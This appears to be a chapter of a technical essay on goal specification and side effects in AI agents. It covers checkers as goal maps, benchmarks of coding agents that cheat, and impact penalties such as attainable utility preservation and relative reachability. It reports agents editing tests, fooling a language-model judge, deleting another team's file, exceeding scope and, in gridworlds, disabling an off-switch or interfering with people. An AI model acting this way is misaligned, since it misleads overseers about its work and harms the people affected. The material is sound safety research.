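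*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) sorts such side constraints into five types. Two types, limits on actions and limits on the process, generally can't be checked from the final state alone. Another type gives a rule for choosing among equally valid solutions. For example, adding "as far left as possible" to the cup instruction leaves only cell 5 and its 32 states.

The paper is about language-model systems that lose side constraints when they shorten a long conversation to save space. This is a fault in the goal encoding. If the shortened text omits a constraint, even a policy that would have respected it receives no information about it.

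### Combining words

Language can express many goals with few words. In the table-top world, eight phrases describe positions for the cup, eight describe positions for the gripper, two describe settings for the lamp and two describe settings for the blind. If an instruction must include at least one phrase, and at most one for each object, these 20 phrases form 9 × 9 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 728 instructions.

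Each final state satisfies 15 of the 728 instructions. If training draws all the instructions equally often, a policy that always succeeds conveys at least log₂(728/15), or about 5.60 bits. With only the 20 single phrases as instructions, this minimum would be 2.32 bits. If "or" and "not" were added, instructions could describe any of the roughly 10⁷⁷ sets of the 256 states. E_S would still be 8 bits, because new instructions don't change what the agent can do.

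The blind appears in 486 of the 728 instructions, so the agent has to learn to work it. Under each of the other 242, the reward is the same wherever the blind ends up. Training on many instructions can therefore produce an agent that is able to change almost everything in the room but has no incentive to preserve what a given request doesn't mention.

An early system of this kind was IMAGINE, from *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). After each episode, a partner described the final state in sentences. The agent added these to its list of goals and used them to train a reward function that scored states against sentences. It then built new sentences from the ones it knew and practised those as well. From "cup in cell 3" and "sponge in cell 5", such an agent might form "sponge in cell 3". The partner has not yet described any state that way,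 so the reward depends on how well the reward function generalises. If the partner never mentions the blind, the agent has no words for a goal about it.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) used goals made of relations between objects, such as one being near another. Its environment, XLand, automatically generated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. The trained agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the held-out tasks, which people could not do either. Their networks clearly represented the goal's structure and how far the goal had been met.

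*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) shows how quickly the combinations grow, even in a simple scene with two drawers and three boxes. Eleven yes-or-no statements cover whether each drawer is open, whether the robot is lifting each box, and whether each box is in each drawer. A goal can require each statement to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. That gives 3¹¹ − 1 = 177,146 combinations, although some are impossible, such as one box being in both drawers. The agent learned what the statements mean from recorded data and used the statements to compute its own rewards for new tasks.

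The instruction sets for language models are now very large. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks and another 1,827 environments in which an automated agent wrote the tasks, their solutions and the Python functions that verify them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software tasks in more than nine programming languages. Picking one of those 800,000 tasks at random gives 19.6 bits of information, but this doesn't measure control from any one starting state, because the tasks start from many different codebases.

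### The checker as the goal map

Let C_g(s) be 1 if the checker passes final state s for instruction g, and 0 if it does not. With n instructions in training, the list of all the verdicts,

φ(s) = (C₁(s), C₂(s), …, Cₙ(s)),

is a goal map. If two states have the same list, they earn the same reward under every instruction, whatever else differs between them. Suppose the only instructions are "cup by the lamp" (cells 5 to 7), "cup at the left end" (cells 1 and 2) and "lamp on". The cup can then satisfy the first, the second or neither, and the lamp is either on or off. There are six possible lists, so E_φ is about 2.58 bits, compared with 8 bits for the full state.

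The wording of the instruction affects this goal map only through the checker. If the agent receives "put the cup by the lamp without touching the blind" but the checker tests only the cup, all 96 states pass, including the 48 in which the blind has moved. The goal encoding then includes the restriction on touching the blind, but the goal map does not. The same happens when a goal photograph shows the lamp's setting but is scored only on the cup.

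*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) makes the goal map explicit. A language model writes each task as a description paired with a program. At the end of the episode, the program tests conditions on the site's final state, such as whether an answer includes the name of a certain apartment building, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Any change to the site that no condition tests is an omitted feature.

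The goal features are harder to identify when the checker is a model. *SIMA 2* (2025) trained an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, using Google's Gemini model both to propose instructions and to score the attempts. The designers used a model because they could not rely on access to the true state of the world or on hand-written rewards. A change that Gemini does not detect has no effect on the reward, while an irrelevant detail that affects its score becomes a goal feature by accident.

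### A coding task scored by tests

Coding tasks usually have simpler checkers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement. The agent receives a software project as it stood before someone fixed a known bug, along with a written description of the bug. When the agent finishes, the training program runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. The state is the whole project, including its documentation and every function, but the reward depends only on whether those tests pass.

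Suppose an agent must repair a function that decides whether a number from 1 to 100 is prime, and the tests try five numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to the hundred numbers. Only one is correct, but 2⁹⁵ pass the tests. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the agent deleted a colleague's notes. A model that has learned from human code will often write the general rule, because people write such functions that way, but it would get the same reward for a function that was right about the five tested numbers and wrong about the rest.

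*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often this matters in 873 recorded attempts from the set used to train one coding model. Of these, 19.4 per cent passed their tests even though the new code behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug description covered. Some may be honest but incomplete repairs, so the figure measures gaps in the tests, not the agent's intentions. Adding more tests is not an easy remedy, because when language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9 per cent of those tests rejected the correct fix.

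The agent may also be able to change the tests, since test files are often part of the project. Whether a test passes depends on both the code and the test, so if the agent can edit the test and the checker runs the edited version, the test file is an upstream feature. If an honest repair passes 60 per cent of the time and an edited test always passes, editing earns more reward on average, and its advantage grows as the task gets harder.

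A designer can restore the original test files before scoring, so that edits to them don't affect the result. *Maco-RL* (2026) did this, and also removed copies of the solution that its models had found in their environments and used to earn reward. Qwen's developers likewise left out the test files that expose the bug, and used an automated reviewer to discard tasks whose descriptions were ambiguous or didn't match the tests.

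### How often agents cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents satisfy the checker instead of the instruction. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a correct function might return 2 where the altered test expects 3. The agents were told to put the description first, so any pass meant that the agent had broken that instruction.

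GPT-5, released in 2025, passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on whole software projects when the tests had one wrong expected value, and 54 per cent when the tests contradicted one another. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests even though they were explicitly told not to. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that passed them without doing what the description required.

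Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered success on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the agent stop and report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 per cent. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with an interval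 of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in rank mean little.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Free space was the goal feature, and the other team's work was an omitted feature. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts only actions that fall outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule. Its automated monitor may miss some of these, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

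One would expect rates like these if training had taught models to control the features that checkers examine, but the tests don't establish that it did, because none of them trained the same model with two different checkers. A model may instead imitate shortcuts from human code, or misjudge which of two contradictory requirements its user cares about. Rates within one company ranged from 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so high rates are not inevitable, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

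Observations made during training are better evidence of cause. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent whose reward came partly from a language model acting as judge. The agent learned to produce outputs that led the judge to pass failed attempts. The researchers added a further check to the judge, and the behaviour stopped in later training runs. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, changing the checker changed how often the robot arm opened the wrong drawer. In both cases the behaviour changed with the reward, but neither experiment shows how much of a finished commercial model's cheating comes from its reward.

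### Limits that nobody states

People rarely list everything an assistant should leave alone, and with other people they seldom need to. Someone told to "put the cup by the lamp" knows not to pull down the blind in the process. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who share such expectations, and its developers usually train it further on judgements of whether its answers served the user's intention. It may therefore respect limits that no checker enforces. If so, conclusions about a robot arm that starts with no knowledge won't carry over to language models.

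This objection is serious. A reward that ignores the blind also gives training no reason to remove a habit of leaving it alone, so a model that starts with the habit might well keep it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests something similar in its title, and its evaluation requires agents to notice risks when users state only the task. The objection is weaker where breaking the limit earns reward, as editing a test can, because training then works against the habit.

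On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make inferring people's intent an explicit aim. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against the opposite error, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and overrides the person's judgement. The guidance on side effects is now a default that users can explicitly override. OpenAI's earlier essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises that guidance as considerations, such as preferring reversible actions and avoiding unpleasant surprises, that the model should weigh against finishing quickly.

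Stating an aim does not show that it was achieved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. One reason the earlier essay gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, which is the problem of the cup and the coaster.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with an earlier version of the Spec on 596 prompts. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the prompts covered only text conversations, so they didn't test what a model does when it can delete files or send messages, which is where an unstated limit matters most.

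Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested the inference directly in *Implicit Intelligence*. They wrote 205 scenarios in which a simple request had hidden requirements, such as those involving privacy, accessibility or the risk of a catastrophe, that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. It was far from reliable, though not nearly as indifferent to the hidden requirements as a reward for the stated task alone would permit. The rate is weak evidence about everyday requests, because the scenarios were designed to be harder than they looked and language models simulated the surroundings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also didn't compare models with and without training on human intent, so we can't tell from their results where the successes came from.

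*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) builds a similar test from vague but harmless instructions for managing software systems. Its tasks are easy to finish but hard to finish safely, and the score rewards staying within scope. If a developer trained an agent on such a score, scope would become a goal feature, and the agent would be rewarded for inferring it.

In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the short problems with contradictory tests when given the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the description and pass all the tests. A second prompt said only to follow the description and leave the tests unmodified, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest prompt told the models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape their code to fit the tests. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per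 cent. The tests were the same each time, so these models responded to the user's intention when the prompt stated it explicitly, but mostly failed to infer it from the shorter instruction.

Explicit limits don't always work either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would count as failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after being told not to.

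## Limiting changes outside the goal features

Agents sometimes complete a task but also change something they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, checking each run for both success and unauthorised actions, such as editing the wrong record. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent also made an unauthorised change. When the request was ambiguous, 38.8 per cent of runs broke a limit, compared with an average of 8.4 per cent for other kinds of task.

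Designers can build such limits into training instead of relying on prompts. Some methods teach the agent separate skills for separate variables, so it can change one variable without disturbing the rest. Others penalise the agent for changing how well it could reach other goals.

### One skill component for each variable

Restricting skill discovery to a robot's coordinates rewards variety in its position but doesn't limit how the skills change everything else. In *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) wanted skills that control each variable separately. In their example, if every driving skill changes speed, steering and headlights together, the agent will struggle to turn on the lights while keeping the car on course.

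Their method, DUSDi, splits the state into variables S¹ to Sᴺ and the skill code into matching components Z¹ to Zᴺ. Training maximises

Σ [I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ I(S⁻ⁱ; Zⁱ)],

where S⁻ⁱ stands for all the variables except Sⁱ. Each component earns reward for the information that its own variable carries about it, and pays a penalty for the information that the other variables carry. In the table-top world, a component that sends the cup to any of eight cells earns up to 3 bits. If it also leaves the lamp on for cells 5 to 8 and off for the rest, the lamp reveals 1 bit about the component, which costs λ bits.

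The weight λ has to be below 1 because some variables can't be separated. The wet ring under the cup, for example, also carries 3 bits about the cup's component. The net reward for moving the cup is then 3 − 3λ, which would be zero if λ were 1. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which leaves 2.7 bits.

Learned discriminators estimate both terms, as in DIAYN. Each estimate is a lower bound, so a weak discriminator can make the penalty too small. An upper bound on the penalty would avoid this but is harder to compute.

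In three test environments, including a simulated household robot, DUSDi scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on a measure of how exclusively each component relates to a single variable, where 1 is perfect. A method that used the same skill codes but rewarded information about the whole state scored at most 0.02. The separated skills also made later tasks easier to learn. DUSDi needs a list of variables, but it also worked from images after another network extracted the objects.

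DUSDi's penalty has a serious gap because it misses side effects that every skill causes equally. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) illustrate this in *Focused Skill Discovery* with a robot arm near a cup of coffee, where the two variables are the gripper's position and whether the coffee has been knocked over. If every gripper skill knocks the coffee over, the spill carries no information about which skill the arm used, so the penalty is zero.

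Suppose a gripper has eight equally likely skills. If one skill always knocks over the coffee and the others never do, the state of the coffee carries 0.54 bits of information about the skill. If all of them knock it over, or none does, it carries 0 bits. A policy with one skill that knocks over the coffee can therefore avoid the penalty if the other seven skills knock it over too. The separation score would probably not detect this either, because it measures which variables and components predict one another.

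### Penalising the change itself

Colaço Carr and colleagues instead penalise any difference between the start and the end of a skill. Let V be the set of variables that skill z is meant to control, and h the history of states and actions since the skill began. The reward is

r(z, h) = Σ rᵢ(z, hⁱ) − ℓ(h, Vᶜ),

where the sum runs over the variables in V. Each rᵢ is an existing skill-discovery reward applied to variable i alone. The penalty ℓ is positive if any variable outside V differs from its starting value, and zero otherwise. Knocking over the coffee now costs the same however many skills do it. Since the penalty compares only the two ends of the skill, however, an agent can raise the blind and lower it again for free.

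The researchers added this penalty to three base methods. VIC rewards final states that identify the skill, DIAYN does the same for every state along the way, and LSD rewards travelling far in a direction that depends on the skill. They tested the resulting methods in three gridworlds, with 16 skills per method and one target variable per skill. FourRooms contains four tools to collect. ForageWorld has two kinds of resource and three plants, which the agent destroys if it walks over them. In MudWorld the agent can't reach a piece of treasure without getting muddy, and it then leaves mud on clean cells until it washes in a puddle.

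In FourRooms, the researchers measured how many final states the agent could reach by running skills one after another. The coverage score is the area under a curve that plots the share of states reached against the number of skills in the chain.

| Base method | Original skills | Focused skills |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 |

DUSDi achieved comparable coverage where it could be applied, so most of this gain probably comes from giving each tool its own skills rather than from the form of the penalty.

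The penalty mattered more in tasks where the agent could damage something. In ForageWorld, where the agent had to gather resources without destroying a plant, agents with focused skills did much better than agents with DUSDi's skills. In MudWorld, where the agent had to fetch the treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells, only agents with focused skills succeeded, and they also failed when the penalty weight was set to zero.

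Colaço Carr and colleagues then gave the agents incomplete rewards that ignored the plants and the trail of mud. Agents with focused skills still completed the full task, while the others collected the incomplete reward but harmed the plants or left mud on the floor. The incomplete reward gave no agent a reason to avoid this damage, but the focused skills already avoided it, and the agent only had to choose among them. Retraining the skills on the incomplete reward might remove that protection.

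These worlds are small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action. The researchers also supplied the variables in advance, including one for each plant, so a plant missing from that list would have had no protection.

### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

A penalty on every change doesn't distinguish moving a box from wedging it in a corner for good. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead penalise changes in what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward for n auxiliary goals as

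R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent that expected someone to switch it off could prevent this without penalty, because staying on only adds to what it can do. In the 2019 gridworlds, a version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch, while the full version, which could plan ahead, did not.

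Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They add a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal from s. γ is the discount per step, and β sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ in any other state.

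In a deterministic world with almost no discounting, the sum is the share of future goals that the agent can still reach. If those goals are the 256 arrangements of the table-top world, the share is 2^E_S / 256, so this method preserves full-state empowerment. If they are the eight cup goals, the method preserves only E_φ. The table shows the share of each set of goals that the agent would lose in two accidents. These lost shares are also the penalty in attainable utility preservation, before multiplying by λ, if each goal is worth 1 when the agent can reach it and 0 when it can't.

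| Auxiliary goals | Blind's cord jams | Cup loses one cell |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cup positions | 0 | 1/8 |
| 2 lamp settings | 0 | 0 |
| 2 blind settings | 1/2 | 0 |
| 256 full arrangements | 1/2 | 1/8 |

So choosing the auxiliary goals also means choosing features, and a feature that none of the goals depends on is unprotected unless it affects one that they do depend on. For example, even the full arrangements don't include whether the table is scratched.

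Multi-goal training already teaches a goal-conditioned agent how to reach its training goals. Krakovna and colleagues use a network of this kind, which takes a state and a goal and estimates the goal's value from that state. Reusing the training goals as auxiliary goals would be convenient, but for an agent trained on cup positions, this would protect the cup and not the window blind.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generated their auxiliary rewards at random over all states, so every recorded feature could affect them. In one gridworld, five such rewards were enough to stop the agent from wedging a box in a corner. Fully random rewards are hard to learn in larger worlds, however. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Turner suggested using auxiliary goals in the same format as the main reward. A penalty based on the position of every air molecule, for example, would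 track the wrong things. But copying the format of a reward for cup positions would again leave out the blind.

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game with patterns of living cells that spread, die and react to the agent. The researchers trained an autoencoder to compress each view into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. Side effects are disturbances to green cells, which did not affect the task reward.

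| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% |

Surprisingly, a single auxiliary reward helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to reach, so an agent can detect the damage by tracking its ability to reach almost any goal. This may be true of the game's green cells but not of a blind that doesn't affect most other things in the room. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked no better than one, and the researchers could not explain why.

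Counting lost options also ignores whether a change is good or bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. A better penalty would need features that distinguish the two and a judgement about their value.

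### A reason to stop other people's changes

Requiring everything else to stay the same causes a further problem when the agent isn't alone. Suppose a designer keeps the eight cup goals but subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the lamp ends up different from how it started, and another 0.5 if the blind does. The outcome still carries at most 3 bits about the goal, because there are only eight goals. But the reward now depends on the lamp and the blind, so the number of final states that earn full reward for a given goal falls from 32 to 8.

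The penalty applies no matter who made the change. Say a person turns off the lamp in 30 per cent of episodes, before the agent has finished. The agent can leave the lamp alone, block the switch in advance, or turn the lamp back on afterwards. Blocking the switch and turning the lamp back on each take one step, which multiplies the final reward by 0.95. The values below are average rewards, as fractions of the reward for succeeding without delay or penalty.

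| What the agent does | Reward for the cup only | Lamp compared with the start | Lamp compared with the agent doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lamp alone | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Blocks the switch | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Turns the lamp back on | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

If the reward penalizes differences between the lamp and its starting state, the agent's best policy is to undo what the person did. If the person is going to remove the bulb instead, which the agent can't undo, its best option is to keep them away from the lamp. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to control the lamp, although it was meant to make the agent leave the lamp alone.

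The mutual information between the goal and the outcome doesn't show this, since the lamp carries 0 bits about the cup goal under all three policies. DUSDi's penalty alone would also not give the agent a reason to interfere, because the person's decision doesn't depend on the skill. But DUSDi also gives the lamp its own skill component, and a person who keeps changing the lamp reduces the information it carries about that component, so the agent could still gain by keeping the person away.

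In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its own goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the researchers penalised any loss of reachable states relative to the start, the agent took the dish, because some states would have become unreachable once the person ate it. Attainable utility preservation had the same effect when it used the starting state for comparison. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli reported an agent that stopped a pallet from reaching a person in a similar gridworld.

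Comparing everything with the starting state has another drawback, which appeared in SafeLife. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also trained an agent there that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. It disturbed fewer green cells than attainable utility preservation did in two of the tasks where little changed by itself. But when new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no task reward. Focused skill discovery also compares each skill's result with its starting state, but its three gridworlds contained no other agents, so those experiments couldn't have revealed interference.

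### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

The usual reply is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The last column of the lamp table uses this comparison. When the person turns off the lamp, it would have been off even if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for turning it back on but not for leaving it off.

Krakovna and colleagues build this into the future-task reward by imagining a second agent that did nothing during the current task. For each future goal, both agents set out from wherever they now are, and the real agent gets credit only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, if they need n and n′ steps, the value of the goal is

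Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′).

A goal that the idle agent can't reach adds no reward, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping it reachable. The researchers proved that in deterministic worlds, an agent with no current task can't earn more of this reward than it would by doing nothing. They didn't prove this for worlds with chance events.

This comparison also detects losses that empowerment misses. Suppose the table-top world has a drawer that is stuck shut, and the agent frees the drawer but breaks the lamp so that it stays off. The agent can reach 256 arrangements both before and after, so E_S is still 8 bits. But only 128 of the original arrangements are still reachable, because the other 128 needed the lamp on. The future-task reward falls by about half if discounting is slight.

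The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode in four small tests. The "reversibility" agent earned an extra reward for still being able to return to its starting state.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase in the way | Box in the way | Two boxes, two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
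| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversibility failed in the last two tests because the agent couldn't finish without some irreversible step, and after that step further side effects didn't lower its reward. These results come from agents that computed the future-task reward exactly. With the learned network, the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. But in a harder puzzle with three boxes, the agent using the network still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

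Penalizing an agent for departing from what would have happened if it had done nothing can backfire, however. If its task is to save a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break, the penalty gives it a reason to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Agents in both the 2018 and the 2019 experiments did this. Filan describes an extreme version, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

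Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, as in the formula for R_AUP. Once the vase is safe, the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone. But this comparison can also remove the incentive to prevent harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Even if the agent receives a penalty for that risk when it opens the door, it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards, because the vase would now break if it did nothing.

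Lindner and colleagues therefore consider the problem unsolved. They suggest using a causal graph to forbid the agent from undoing the consequences of its goal, such as the vase being safe, while letting it undo other effects, such as the open door. This would need the same kind of detailed causal knowledge as Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives. They also point out that doing nothing can be harmful. An agent driving on a motorway would crash if it did nothing, and many kinds of damage look minor compared with a crash.

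The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts λ while the system runs and gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, and if that definition leaves out the blind, the guarantee doesn't cover it.
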